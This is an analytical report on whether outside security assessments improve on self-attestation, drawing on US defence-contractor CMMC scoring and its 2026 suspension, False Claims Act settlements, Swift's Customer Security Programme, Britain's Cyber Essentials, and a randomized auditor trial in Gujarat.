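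Henderson and Spence (2022), in *Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC)*, list "FIPS-validated cryptography" as the most common unmet requirement, ahead of multi-factor login. To meet it, a contractor needs encryption software that has passed a government testing programme. A company can encrypt everything with a sound method and still lose 3 points because its software lacks this validation.

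The announcement of the survey may have had more effect than the assessments. After the announcement, DIBCAC noticed that many contractors were lowering their own scores. More than 150 scores fell by over 100 points, and one went from 110 to −203. A score of −203 would mean that the company didn't limit access to authorised users, so it may have reported the second figure as carelessly as the first. Some scores rose considerably, and DIBCAC suspected that many contractors had misunderstood the requirements. Still, the timing suggests that the prospect of a check led companies that no assessor had visited to report their scores more accurately.

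There is much less evidence that the checks reduced harm. King describes one company that had an intrusion soon after DIBCAC told it what to correct. The company identified and dealt with the intrusion, which he thinks it might not have managed without the assessment. That is plausible, but it is a single case, and King, the director of the assessment centre, chose it himself.

King put DIBCAC's capacity at just over 100 assessments a year. At that rate, it could check roughly 300 of the tens of thousands of contractors with the clause in their contracts in the three years that a score remains valid.

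### MORSECORP's missing 246 points

MORSECORP, a software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, worked for the Army and the Air Force. In January 2021 it reported a score of 104, implying that it was missing at most six requirements. In July 2022 an outside cybersecurity consultant told the company that its score was actually −142. Under the department's weights, a company must miss at least 56 requirements, more than half the list, to score that low.

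MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the government's database. Its head of security, Kevin Berich, sued the company and its chief executive in January 2023, according to Foley & Lardner (2025). The government subpoenaed the company about two months later. MORSECORP updated its score in June 2023, 11 months after hearing from the consultant.

In March 2025 MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million and admitted the facts listed in the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. For more than four years it used an outside email host without making sure that the host met security requirements equivalent to the FedRAMP Moderate level. It also had no consolidated security plan for each of its systems until January 2021, the month it reported its score of 104. The scoring rules don't allow an assessment without a plan, so the company either had just finished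 one or had no proper basis for its score.

The company admitted that it hadn't fully implemented the controls at any time from January 2018 to February 2023. For both scores to be right, it would have had to dismantle much of its security in the 18 months between January 2021 and July 2022, though some of the 246-point difference could reflect changes during that time.

*For Better or MORSE* (Byers, Chao and colleagues, 2025) calls this the first settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score promptly after a third party gave it a lower one. The consultant had done an outside assessor's job, but only the client received the result, and the government found out because an employee sued.

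### Punishing false scores afterwards

Berich sued under the False Claims Act, which makes companies liable for knowingly submitting false claims for government money. A contractor can be liable if it bills the government while hiding that it hasn't met the contract's security requirements. Courts can award three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim of up to $27,018 in 2023. A contractor that sends a monthly invoice for three years makes 36 claims, so the penalties alone could come to about $973,000.

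The Act also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf. The whistleblower files a sealed complaint, and the government investigates and decides whether to join the case. According to *Our Successes*, a page by Berich's lawyers at the Whistleblower Law Collaborative, a successful whistleblower gets 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. Berich received $851,000, or 18.5%.

Unlike assessing everyone in advance, this puts most of the cost on companies accused of lying. Honest contractors don't have to pay an assessor, and the government doesn't have to find thousands of assessors. Insiders are also well placed to detect a false score. A head of security sees the network every day and knows which accounts are still open, while an assessor sees it for a few days, after the company has had months of notice.

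A posted score makes it easier to bring a case against a contractor for a false statement, because it puts a specific claim on record that prosecutors can compare with the evidence. Self-attestation is worth more when a false statement has legal consequences, even if nobody checks the statement when it is made.

The Justice Department has used the Act against cybersecurity failures since October 2021 under its Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative. Arnold & Porter's *DOJ's Civil-Cyber Fraud Initiative Strikes Again* (2025) counts MORSECORP's as the ninth settlement, and the two largest were for $11 million each.

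A later case shows that enforcement can start without a whistleblower. LOGZONE, a Navy contractor in Huntsville, Alabama, gave itself a perfect score of 110 in October 2021. According to the Department of Justice settlement agreement, a DIBCAC medium assessment in February 2024 scored it at −170. A score that low is possible only if at least 76 requirements are unmet. In June 2026 the company agreed to pay $507,144, half of it restitution. DefenseScoop's *Defense contractor settles cybersecurity False Claims Act allegations* (2026) notes that the company did not admit liability. The disputed claims for payment continue until March 2025, so LOGZONE apparently kept billing the Navy for 13 months after the assessment.

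LOGZONE paid exactly twice the restitution. If that restitution roughly equals what a company gains from a false score, lying is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is at least one in two. Triple damages would lower that break-even chance to one in three, before any penalties for individual claims. The real chance is surely far smaller. Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) describes the LOGZONE settlement as the first publicly reported in a fiscal year that was already more than eight months old. Legal bills and the fear of losing government work add to the deterrent, but probably not enough to make lying unprofitable.

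Whistleblowers are also least likely to come forward at small contractors, where the person who knows the score is false may be the one who entered it. The reward is smaller there too. A whistleblower in a case the size of LOGZONE's would have received about $76,000 to $152,000, which is poor compensation for losing a career in a close-knit industry.

The Act does little about honest mistakes, which DIBCAC thought might explain many of the bad scores. It is also slow, with more than four years passing between MORSECORP's false score and the settlement, and a lawsuit can't recover stolen designs. A consultant still had to work out MORSECORP's true score, and DIBCAC had to work out LOGZONE's. The threat of prosecution can reduce the number of outside assessments a government needs, but it is credible only if the government still has some done.

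### Higher scores, less confidence

Two surveys of defence contractors came out in the same week of August 2026. CyberSheath, which sells compliance services to contractors, commissioned one of them. *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the survey's 302 respondents gave themselves an average score of 51, a record, up from 33 the year before. But only 65% were extremely or very confident that their score was accurate, down from 89% in 2025 and 94% in 2024.

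The survey took place in May, so the drop wasn't a reaction to the suspension of outside certification in July. In May, contractors still expected that many of them would need an outside assessor from November. That may have led some to look at their scores more critically, much as contractors did after DIBCAC's announcement in 2022.

The other survey, *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps*, came from Kiteworks, which sells software for exchanging sensitive data. It found that 96% of contractors were confident their score would hold up under scrutiny, but only 29% had both a current score on file and the evidence to support it. The two surveys' confidence figures differ sharply, perhaps partly because CyberSheath's counts only the two strongest answers.

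Both companies benefit when contractors worry about their scores, so the alarming figures call for some caution. CyberSheath's average was below zero in every survey before 2025, while the 16 contractors that DIBCAC re-scored in 2022 had officially reported an average of 56. The samples are different, but contractors may be more candid with a pollster than with their biggest customer. Neither survey involved re-scoring contractors, so the record average could come from better security, more generous scoring or a different mix of respondents.

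## CMMC certification and its suspension in 2026

The Department of Defense spent about seven years preparing the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), then suspended its outside-assessment stage four months before it was due to begin.

### From the first version to the first contracts

The Department of Defense announced CMMC in 2019. That December, Congress told it to develop a framework for contractors' cybersecurity, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025). The department set out the first version in an interim rule in September 2020. Its *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2023) dates the start of a planned five-year phase-in to 30 November 2020.

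Contractors complained that the scheme was complicated and had too many requirements. According to GAO, they worried most about the cost of outside assessments. Many of the complaints came from small businesses, which make up about three-quarters of the industry. In November 2021 the department announced CMMC 2.0, a simpler version that had fewer levels, let more contractors assess themselves, and kept outside assessors for companies with more sensitive information. The department had therefore already partly returned to self-assessment because of cost, almost five years before the suspension.

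The rule that established CMMC 2.0 took effect on 16 December 2024, but the requirements could not enter contracts until a second rule took effect on 10 November 2025. The Department of Defense (2024) planned four phases over three years, but only the first began. In Phase I, contractors assessed themselves. Phase II, due in November 2026, would have made many of them hire an outside assessor before they could compete for a contract. Phase III would have added the strictest assessments a year later, and Phase IV would have extended the scheme to all covered contracts in November 2028.

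### Three levels and very few new requirements

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Who assesses, and how often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information, which is not intended for the public | 15 | The contractor, every year |
| 2 | Controlled unclassified information | 110 | The contractor or an outside firm (C3PAO), depending on how sensitive the information is, every three years |
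| 3 | Controlled unclassified information for the highest-priority programmes | The same 110, plus 24 | The department's own assessors at DIBCAC, every three years, once the contractor has passed Level 2 |

At every level, the contractor also has to affirm each year that it still complies.

Contractors already had to meet the 15 requirements at Level 1 and the 110 at Level 2 before CMMC existed. Level 3 added 24 that were new to most contractors, but the department planned to use that level only for select contracts. At Level 2, CMMC mainly changed who decided whether a contractor met the requirements. If the department had completed the rollout, researchers could have compared outside assessment with self-assessment against the same 110 requirements, which is very hard to do with SOC 2 or FedRAMP.

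### How the assessors got approved

A firm that wants to assess contractors needs approval from the Cyber AB, a non-profit. The department doesn't pay the Cyber AB for this work, and candidate firms pay it an application fee and an activation fee. When the inspector general examined the process, a candidate had to meet 12 requirements, including ones on insurance, foreign ownership and certified staff. It also had to pass a Level 2 assessment of its own network by DIBCAC.

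The auditors read the files of 11 of the 48 firms that the Cyber AB had authorised by September 2023. They didn't choose the firms at random, so the results may not hold for the other 37. They found three failures:

- For two firms, the Cyber AB had no signed agreement or code of conduct. Its chief executive said the documents might have gone missing when it moved to a new computer system.
- For four firms, it hadn't checked that the person responsible for quality control was certified. It didn't think the job needed technical skills, and the department had stated the requirement only orally.
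- For all 11 firms, it hadn't properly verified that both a certified assessor and a certified quality lead worked there.

The Cyber AB, the accreditation body, asked for a business email address for each person a firm listed as an employee and accepted it if it matched the firm's usual format. The auditors pointed out that a former employee can still have a working address if the firm never deleted it. The Cyber AB was therefore relying on candidate firms to close former employees' accounts, one of the controls those firms would later check at other companies.

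The auditors also accompanied DIBCAC on its assessments of three candidate firms. They disagreed with only two of its 330 findings, both about disabling inactive accounts. One firm hadn't set how long an account could go unused before being disabled, but DIBCAC passed it because it had only two employees. The other had a rule for individual accounts but not for shared ones. A single unmet requirement means failure, so the auditors thought neither firm should have passed.

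DIBCAC's parent agency conceded the first case but disputed the second on the grounds that the firm's cloud system didn't allow shared accounts, which seems a fair answer. The auditors agreed on the other 328 findings, which is mildly reassuring, though they examined the same evidence on the same days.

Most of these failures are about record-keeping. The auditors didn't test the firms' assessments of contractors, so the audit can't show whether any firm did bad work. But the department had nobody checking the approvals. The chief information officer's office planned to rely on an international standard for accreditation bodies, but the Cyber AB didn't have to meet that standard until December 2026 at the earliest. When the audit came out, five of its ten recommendations were unresolved. The department promised that every firm would have to be reauthorised before certifying contractors under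 the new rule, and DIBCAC said it would review a quarter of its recent assessments of assessor firms.

### Too few assessors, or too few yet

By December 2025 there were 92 authorised firms and 633 certified assessors, 290 of them qualified to lead a team. Another 14 firms had passed DIBCAC's assessment and were waiting for authorisation, and 14 more were waiting for DIBCAC to assess them. DIBCAC could do only about 100 assessments of any kind a year, so the government's shortage of assessors limited how fast the private supply could grow.

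In March 2026 GAO found that the department had no documented plan for a shortage of assessors. Officials said the supply was outside their control and that they could always waive the requirement. GAO objected that waivers wouldn't fix the underlying problem, and that too many would undermine the scheme's purpose. Under the department's own policy, waivers also weren't appropriate for some work, including contracts that only companies with security clearances could perform. The department accepted GAO's recommendation to plan for such problems, and four months later it suspended the requirement for everyone.

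The severity of the assessor shortage would have depended on how many companies needed a certificate. CyberSheath, in a press release on Business Wire, put the number at 118,000, with 88 firms to assess them. Certifying that many companies every three years would take nearly 3,300 assessments a month. In *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026), experts called for thousands of assessors to cut waiting times and fees.

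But the firms were not obviously overwhelmed. Between July 2025 and February 2026 they issued roughly 95 certificates a month, about one per firm. The worst of the shortage would have come later, as the requirement spread to more contracts, and the department could have slowed the rollout to match supply.

The department's own staff weren't ready either. Its programme managers have to decide how sensitive a contract's information is, which determines the CMMC level bidders need. By September 2025, only 267 people had completed the introductory CMMC course. The programme office hoped about 113,000 would take it within a year.

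### Certificates and a 97% pass rate

Contractors began getting certified well before any contract could require it. *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025), a table from the compliance vendor ISI, shows 89 completed Level 2 assessments by April 2025, all successful, and 277 by July, 269 of them successful. Elevate Consult's *CMMC Town Hall Reveals Critical Level 2 Updates for Defense Contractors* reports 896 final certificates, 36 conditional ones, and 110 assessments in progress as of February 2026.

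A pass rate of 97% is surprisingly high given the very low scores that DIBCAC gave 16 contractors in 2022. Self-selection could explain the difference, because the early candidates were volunteers and companies that expected to fail had reason to wait until they were ready. Lenient assessors could also explain it, since contractors choose and pay their assessors. DIBCAC could test these explanations by re-scoring a random sample of certified contractors, but there seem to be no published results from such a check.

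### What certification cost

*What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, separates costs that critics of CMMC often combine. The department estimated that a small company would spend about $102,000 on its first outside assessment at Level 2. About $31,000 of that would go to the assessor and the rest to preparation, documents and staff time. The Small Business Administration estimated that total costs could reach about $594,000.

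The SBA's figure is much higher mainly because it includes the cost of the controls themselves, such as new login tools, encryption and security staff. The department left these out because contractors have been required to have them since 2017. If both estimates are right, the assessor's fee is about 5% of the total, and the whole assessment is about 17%.

The suspension therefore saves a small contractor that keeps to its contract at most about a sixth of the SBA's figure, and less if it prepares carefully for its self-assessment. A contractor can save the rest only by not putting the controls in place, which would break its contract. Some contractors will probably do this now that they are less likely to face an outside assessment.

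Other costs had less to do with security. CSIS reports that large contractors increasingly demanded Level 2 from small suppliers that held no sensitive information, in case they received some later. Companies new to defence work also had to pay for controls and an assessment before they could compete for a first contract, which favoured existing contractors. The department could reduce both problems and keep outside assessment by limiting which suppliers need Level 2 and by lending newcomers the money, for which CSIS suggests ten-year loans.

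### The suspension of July 2026

On 13 July 2026 the department issued two memoranda. One set up a task force to reform CMMC and asked industry for comments, and the other told contracting officers how to handle current solicitations and contracts (Fuentes, Nagel and colleagues, *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II* (2026) explains that the officers were to remove requirements for outside assessment at Level 2 and for DIBCAC's assessment at Level 3.

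The department mainly argued that CMMC kept companies out of defence work. *DOD's Cyber Certification Pause May Heighten FCA Risks* (Ramish and Prince, 2026) quotes a memorandum in which the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, called the programme "structurally incompatible" with the need to expand the defence industry quickly. The head of the Small Business Administration called it an "untenable barrier". In Air University's *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, Davies linked the decision to the administration's plan to rebuild American industry.

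According to Hive Systems' *Update on the CMMC Pause*, her office gave the Cyber AB a somewhat different list, which included poorly defined sensitive information, outdated standards and too much focus on compliance. These are complaints about the standard and about how the department labels its data. Outside assessment doesn't make either problem worse, except that companies pay more to find out that their instructions are unclear.

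The controls are still binding, contractors must still report cyber incidents, and the Department of War still assesses a few selected contractors itself. But the department says CMMC can now require only self-assessments, at Levels 1 and 2. Contractors can still pay to be certified voluntarily, and Secureframe (2026) reports that Matt Travis, the Cyber AB's chief executive, continued to recommend certification as the highest level of assurance.

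Lawfare published an argument that the suspension is legally vulnerable. A department normally has to give public notice and invite comments before it substantively changes a rule, but this one made the change by memorandum.

### The responses and the October options

Comments were due by 14 August. On 9 September, Davies said that more than 1,100 responses had arrived, with over 10,000 pages of documents, and that people rather than AI were reading them. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* that Davies said more than half of the respondents favoured the suspension and some reform.

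That is weak evidence of what contractors want. People who answer such a request are not a random sample, some responses came from groups, and many didn't come from contractors. Hive Systems' *CMMC Pause*, which summarises two October articles by Federal News Network, says the department's internal summaries covered 997 responses, 509 of them from the defence industry.

The details supported the department's case less than Davies's summary did. Respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, documentation and uncertainty over what information they had to protect. Some also mentioned the cost of outside assessments. Licences and specialised systems are largely costs of meeting the controls, which the suspension left in force.

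By late October the task force had outlined several options:

- In the short term, the department could give assessors more consistent guidance, label sensitive information better, and explain which systems need protection.
- Over a longer period, it could recognise work that companies had done under other security schemes, change the deadlines for fixing some gaps, and move to Revision 3 of the NIST standard.
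- It could also restart Phase II in a narrower form.

Better labels may matter most, because an assessor can't decide which systems to examine if the contractor doesn't know which files are sensitive. In a September post, the chief information officer's office acknowledged complaints that the department's own marking was "inconsistent". Revision 3, which NIST published in May 2024, would take longer. Officials told GAO that updating the assessors' training and exams could take up to a year after the department finalises new rules.

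The department had approved none of these options by the end of October, and it doesn't seem to have set a new date for Phase II since.

### "Compliance doesn't equal security"

In September, Davies defended the suspension by saying that "compliance doesn't equal security", much as the payment card council's spokesman had defended its standard after the Target breach. She also objected to point-in-time assessments and said that CMMC covered data protection but not the machines on a production line, where an attack could stop a factory from making weapons.

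Both criticisms are reasonable, but they apply just as much to self-assessment, so neither is a reason to prefer it to outside assessment. A contractor that scores itself uses the same 110 requirements, also ignores the production line, and does a full assessment only once every three years. If the standard is out of date, it should be updated, and if checks are too infrequent, they should be done more often.

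The cost argument is stronger. A small machine shop may well decide that defence work isn't worth $100,000 in assessment costs, and the department would then lose a supplier whose security may have been good. The department also has to weigh a delay in buying equipment, which is certain, against the risk that someone will steal a design.

The Cyber AB replies that self-attestation has already failed. Audits and re-scoring of contractors' own claims mostly support this, but they don't show that private assessors would have done better, because DIBCAC and the inspector general did most of that work, and neither depends on contractors for its income. The Cyber AB also calls CMMC's private market of assessors "the converse of bureaucracy" and says it supports cutting duplicate documents and inconsistent interpretations. Arrington (2026), a former chief information officer of the department, took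 a similar view in *CMMC Works. Now let’s sharpen it* and thought this was the wrong time to loosen the standard.

Every party to this dispute has a stake in the outcome. The Cyber AB earns fees from assessor firms, which had paid for training and for their own assessments because they expected certification to be mandatory. Davies's department has promised to buy weapons faster and from more companies, so it benefits from placing fewer conditions on its suppliers. The SBA exists to help small businesses and isn't accountable for stolen military data.

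The department asked for comments on which of the 110 controls reduce risk and which mostly create administrative work. A good answer could make the standard cheaper to meet under any system of assessment. But the department also asked about "leveraging and optimizing self-attestation capabilities", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, although CMMC was meant to replace self-attestation.

### Did contractors improve before the deadline?

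Phase II never took effect, so nobody can compare breaches before and after it. The remaining question is whether contractors improved their security because they expected an outside assessment.

Hundreds of contractors paid for a CMMC assessment and earned a certificate before there was a general requirement. Unless nearly all of their assessors were careless, those companies had most of the controls in place on the day of the assessment. The certificates don't show what the companies had beforehand. Some had probably complied for years and wanted proof to show customers.

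The record average score in the survey that Poireault reported is much weaker evidence, because contractors supplied the scores themselves.

The complaints about cost may be the best evidence. If a company bought encryption and login tools only when CMMC approached, it most likely did so because it expected someone to check. In that case, much of the spending that critics blame on CMMC went on security that contractors had already promised, and that some had falsely reported having. Some of the money surely went on consultants and documents instead, but the published summaries don't show how much.

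The suspension also provides a way to test whether the prospect of an assessment was driving the improvement. If it was, contractors' spending on controls should have slowed after 13 July, especially among companies that had planned for an assessment in late 2026 and hadn't yet had one. The posted scores won't show this reliably, because a contractor that no longer expects a check has less reason to report its score honestly. DIBCAC would have to visit a random sample of those companies and find out when they bought and switched on each control.

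## Swift and Cyber Essentials: the same controls, self-reported and checked

Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, completed the move from self-attestation to outside assessment that CMMC never completed. Its customers reported on their own security for four years, and since 2021 they have needed an independent assessment against much the same list of controls. In Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, a company answers a questionnaire about five kinds of control and can then pay for a hands-on test of the same five.

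### The Bangladesh Bank theft and Swift's controls

In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and used its Swift connection to order payments from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They tried to move almost $1 billion. Most of the orders failed, but $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines.

The thieves sent the orders through a real customer's usual connection, so they didn't need to break into Swift's own network. Swift had about 11,600 users in 2022, according to *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2023) by the National Bank of Belgium (NBB), which leads the central banks that oversee Swift. Each user runs its own computers, and any of them could give thieves a way in.

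Swift launched its Customer Security Programme in 2016. The first version had 27 controls, 16 mandatory and 11 advisory, according to Swift's 2021 slide deck *Staying secure and resilient*. They include separating a bank's Swift computers from the rest of its network, managing staff identities, and maintaining physical security. By 2021 there were 31 controls, 22 of them mandatory.

At the end of 2017, Swift customers only had to state which controls they had. A year later they had to comply with the mandatory ones. On average, 77% of customers reported meeting a given control in January 2018, and 94% did in January 2019. For the control that the fewest customers reported meeting, the figure rose from 52% to 86%. The average reached 97% in January 2021, before customers had to have their answers checked independently.

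Some of that rise was probably real, but banks also had a new reason to hide gaps, because in the second round admitting a gap meant admitting they had broken a rule. Self-reports don't show which banks fixed their gaps and which stopped admitting them.

Banks also put pressure on each other, because a bank can ask to see another's attestation before doing business with it. Swift credited this with driving both attestation and compliance. The pressure doesn't depend on an assessor, but a bank benefits from a good attestation whether or not it is true.

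### Independent assessors, often from the same bank

Swift first planned to require independent assessments for the 2020 attestations, but the requirement took effect a year later. The assessor can come from an outside firm or from the bank's own risk, compliance or internal audit staff. About half of the customers that use an independent assessor choose an internal one.

Internal auditors don't run the systems they check, so their assessment is better than having the IT department assess its own work. But nobody outside the bank examines the claim, so in that sense it is still self-attestation. Swift's *Cybersecurity is a community effort* (2022) also stresses that the assessment is "not an audit" and therefore costs less and takes less time.

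The table's 2021 figures come from Swift, and those for 2022 and 2023 come from NBB's 2023 report and NBB's *Financial Market Infrastructures and Payment Services* (2024).

| End of year | Customers that attested | Reported meeting every mandatory control | Used an independent assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 89% | Similar to 2022 | More than 94% |
| 2022 | 87% | 79% | 96% |
| 2023 | 86% | 84% | 93% |

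The 79% is lower than Swift's earlier averages because a customer that misses a single control counts as failing, as in Verizon's full-compliance figures for card companies. It also covers only customers that attested, so about 69% of all customers reported full compliance at the end of 2022. Customers with an independently assessed attestation send about 99% of Swift's traffic, but thieves can succeed by finding a single poorly protected bank.

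Reported compliance did not visibly fall when independent assessments began. NBB describes compliance in 2022 as in line with 2020 and 2021, although the number of mandatory controls rose from 19 to 23 over that time. If many banks had been exaggerating, the first assessments should have lowered the figures, as the US Defense Department's checks lowered contractors' scores.

Perhaps the banks had mostly told the truth. They are used to regulators and many employ auditors, so they may have understood the questions better than a small defence contractor would. They may also have fixed their gaps before the assessment. Or the assessors, half of whom were colleagues of the people they assessed, may have been too lenient. In mid-2023 Swift began certifying assessors, partly because the quality of their work was inconsistent, according to NBB.

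Swift could test the reliability of internal assessments by comparing banks that used internal assessors with banks of similar size that used external ones. If the external assessors found full compliance much less often, that would cast doubt on the internal assessments. A better test would be to have outsiders re-examine a random sample of banks that had passed.

Swift identified more than 1,100 active user codes that only receive messages. Starting with the 2023 version of its rules, Swift lets customers that declare themselves receiving-only skip the independent assessment, and instead blocks them from sending messages. The block protects other banks from fraudulent orders even if the customer's attestation is inaccurate.

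### Three years without a reported fraud

Swift told its overseers that customers reported no incident involving a fraudulent message in 2021, 2022 or 2023. The years 2021 and 2022 were the first without such fraud since the programme began. This count is probably more reliable than most breach statistics, because a bank is more likely to notice missing money than copied data. NBB took the lack of customer cases in 2022 as a sign that the programme worked.

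That may be right about the programme as a whole, but it is poor evidence that the independent assessments worked. The first assessments weren't due until 31 December 2021, so almost a year of the fraud-free period came before the deadline. NBB also describes a downward trend in customer cases over the years, and banks self-attested for most of those years.

The assessments could still have helped before they were due, since banks had known for some time that they were coming. But Swift had also introduced tools that monitor payments in real time and block suspicious ones, and it was sharing technical details of attacks among its customers. Either measure could have stopped a theft at a bank with mediocre controls.

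### Five controls and two levels of checking

Cyber Essentials began with a much shorter list than Swift's. Anne W, in *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, traces it to investigations of attacks on several large organisations by a forerunner of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), where she is head of industry assurance. The attackers were capable but used ordinary techniques, and the investigators concluded that one or more of five controls would have stopped them from getting further:

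- Firewalls, which limit what anyone can reach from the internet.
- Secure configuration, which includes turning off services that a device doesn't need.
- User access control, which gives accounts only to authorised people and limits each account to what its user needs.
- Malware protection, which stops known malicious software and untrusted programs from running.
- Security update management, which means installing fixes for known flaws.

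Cyber Essentials launched in June 2014, and a company called IASME has run it for the government since 2020. At the basic level, an applicant fills in an online questionnaire, a board member signs it, and an assessor reviews the answers and supporting documents. This falls between self-attestation and a full outside assessment, because an outsider reads the answers but doesn't inspect the computers. At the Plus level, an assessor also tests a sample of the applicant's devices and systems. Both certificates last a year.

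IASME's *Important Update* (2026) describes stricter marking from April 2026. A company now fails automatically if it doesn't use multi-factor login on every cloud service that offers it, or doesn't install critical updates within 14 days. At the basic level, though, the assessor still relies on the company's own answers.

### What the government's evaluation measured

The government-commissioned *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (Pye Tait Consulting, 2024) surveyed 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. It didn't measure breaches or closely match the two groups, and it reached the first group mainly through the companies that sell the certificates.

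Most certificate holders (82%) were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. But organisations without a certificate also felt knowledgeable and confident about security, so confidence is not a useful guide to who is secure.

A more revealing question was how far certificate holders would have put each control in place if they had never been certified. On a scale where 10 meant "the full extent", their average answers ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. Taken literally, these answers mean the scheme changed very little. Pye Tait Consulting suspects that some respondents were overconfident, and one of its interviews supports that: a large company said it had 500 to 600 end-of-life machines that nobody would have been monitoring without Cyber Essentials.

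The evaluation also cites two studies of the controls themselves. One analysed 200 flaws that attackers could exploit from the internet and found that the controls dealt with 99% of them. The other examined 20 small and medium-sized companies, which had 137 such flaws between them. The controls fully dealt with 69% and partly with another 29%. Both studies support having the controls, but neither tested whether a certificate makes a company more likely to have them.

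### The 92% insurance figure

The most quoted statistic about Cyber Essentials is that certified organisations are 92% less likely to make a cyber insurance claim. The Record reports that Feryal Clark, then the cyber security minister, cited it in October 2024 and concluded that "Cyber Essentials is working".

Anne W says the figure comes from the provider of the free insurance that companies get with a certificate. The insurance covers up to £25,000 and is only for UK-based companies that have a turnover below £20 million and certify their whole organisation. Anne W describes the comparison group only as organisations without certification. An earlier version of the figure, an 80% reduction based on claims in 2022, compared certified companies with uncertified holders of the same policy.

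Selection effects probably inflate the figure. Fewer than 1% of eligible British organisations held a certificate in early 2024, and a company that volunteers for a security scheme is likely to be more careful than most. Certified companies may also claim less for reasons unrelated to security, since a company that got the free policy automatically might forget it exists or claim on a larger policy elsewhere. Uncertified policyholders presumably chose to buy their insurance, perhaps because they felt at risk.

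To explain the whole difference, these effects would have to make certified companies about one-twelfth as likely to claim even without the scheme. If certified companies would have made 60% fewer claims anyway, or 40 for every 100 from uncertified companies, the scheme would still have to account for the drop from 40 to 8, an 80% reduction. The controls probably prevent a good many claims, but the published figures don't allow a proper estimate of how many.

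The statistic is much weaker evidence about the effect of checking. The NCSC website attributes the 92% to organisations "with the Cyber Essentials controls in place", but the insurer compared companies with and without a certificate. Many companies say they have the controls without being certified. In a 2023 government survey that Pye Tait cites, 20% of businesses, and 61% of large ones, reported following the controls in all five areas. Comparing certified companies with uncertified ones that also had the controls would come much closer to isolating the effect of the certificate.

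The 92% figure puts a rough limit on how much the hands-on test can add. In the year to February 2024, 31,294 organisations were certified, and 9,905 of them also had Plus. If the insured companies had the same mix, then even if those with Plus made no claims, the others must have made at least 88% fewer claims than uncertified companies for the overall figure to reach 92%. So most of the companies with this low claims rate, whatever caused it, had computers that no assessor had tested.

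### When the test follows the questionnaire

The effect of checking is easier to see in Plus, because the same company first answers the questions and then has an assessor test the answers. Marl International, a lighting manufacturer in Cumbria, found it already had about 90% of what the questionnaire required. Its IT manager told Pye Tait Consulting that the Plus assessment then found things that "weren't quite right" and that the company could fix. A useful outside check should find such problems, though the evaluation presents Marl as a success story.

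According to the NCSC, a wealth management company asked more than 2,800 partner firms to get Cyber Essentials Plus and saw about 80% fewer security incidents. There seems to have been no comparison group, and the firms may have added controls and had them tested at the same time, so the basic certificate might have led to the same fall.

IASME found through its audits that a small number of companies had also passed the test without fixing the problem, by installing missing updates only on the devices the assessor had sampled. Suppose an assessor picks 10 of a company's 200 laptops and finds that they lack updates. The company updates those 10, the assessor checks them again, and the company passes with the other 190 still vulnerable.

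Since April 2026 the assessor has had to test a new random sample as well as the old one. A company that updated only the first 10 laptops would now fail, and after a second failure it would also lose the basic certificate. The new sample is less likely to catch a company that updated most of its laptops. If 19 of the other 190 laptops still lacked updates, a new sample of 10 would miss all of them about 34% of the time.

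IASME doesn't seem to publish how many companies fail the Plus test at the first attempt. That figure would show how often companies that pass the questionnaire don't meet the standard. Until this year it would have been hard to interpret, because companies could change their questionnaire answers after seeing their Plus results. Under the April rules, companies have to finalise their answers before testing starts.

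IASME will therefore have both answers and test results for thousands of companies, and could publish how often the two differ on each control. Companies that choose Plus expect a test and prepare for it, so their answers are probably more accurate than average. To find out how accurate the other companies' answers are, IASME would have to test a random sample of those that had only asked for the basic certificate.

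## A randomized trial of who pays the auditor

Nobody seems to have run a randomized trial of security assessors. The closest substitute comes from India, where researchers changed the way about half of a group of factories got their pollution auditors, then had independent experts measure the pollution again. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors reported more honestly under the new system and that the factories polluted less.

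### How plants bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly audits for plants that could cause serious pollution. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured air and water pollution. The firm sent its report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

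The scheme had safeguards like those in many security schemes. The regulator certified the auditors, who needed relevant degrees. A firm couldn't audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports.

Even so, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. The low fees also suggested this. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Given what they were paid, many auditors can't have been taking all the samples. Fees can be checked the same way in security. An anonymous customer described buying a $6,000 package from Delve that included a 200-hour penetration test, so the test was priced at no more than $30 an hour.

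### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat for two audit years, 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put 233 plants under a new system and left the other 240 in the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever the report concluded.
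- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditor's plant readings. They came unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
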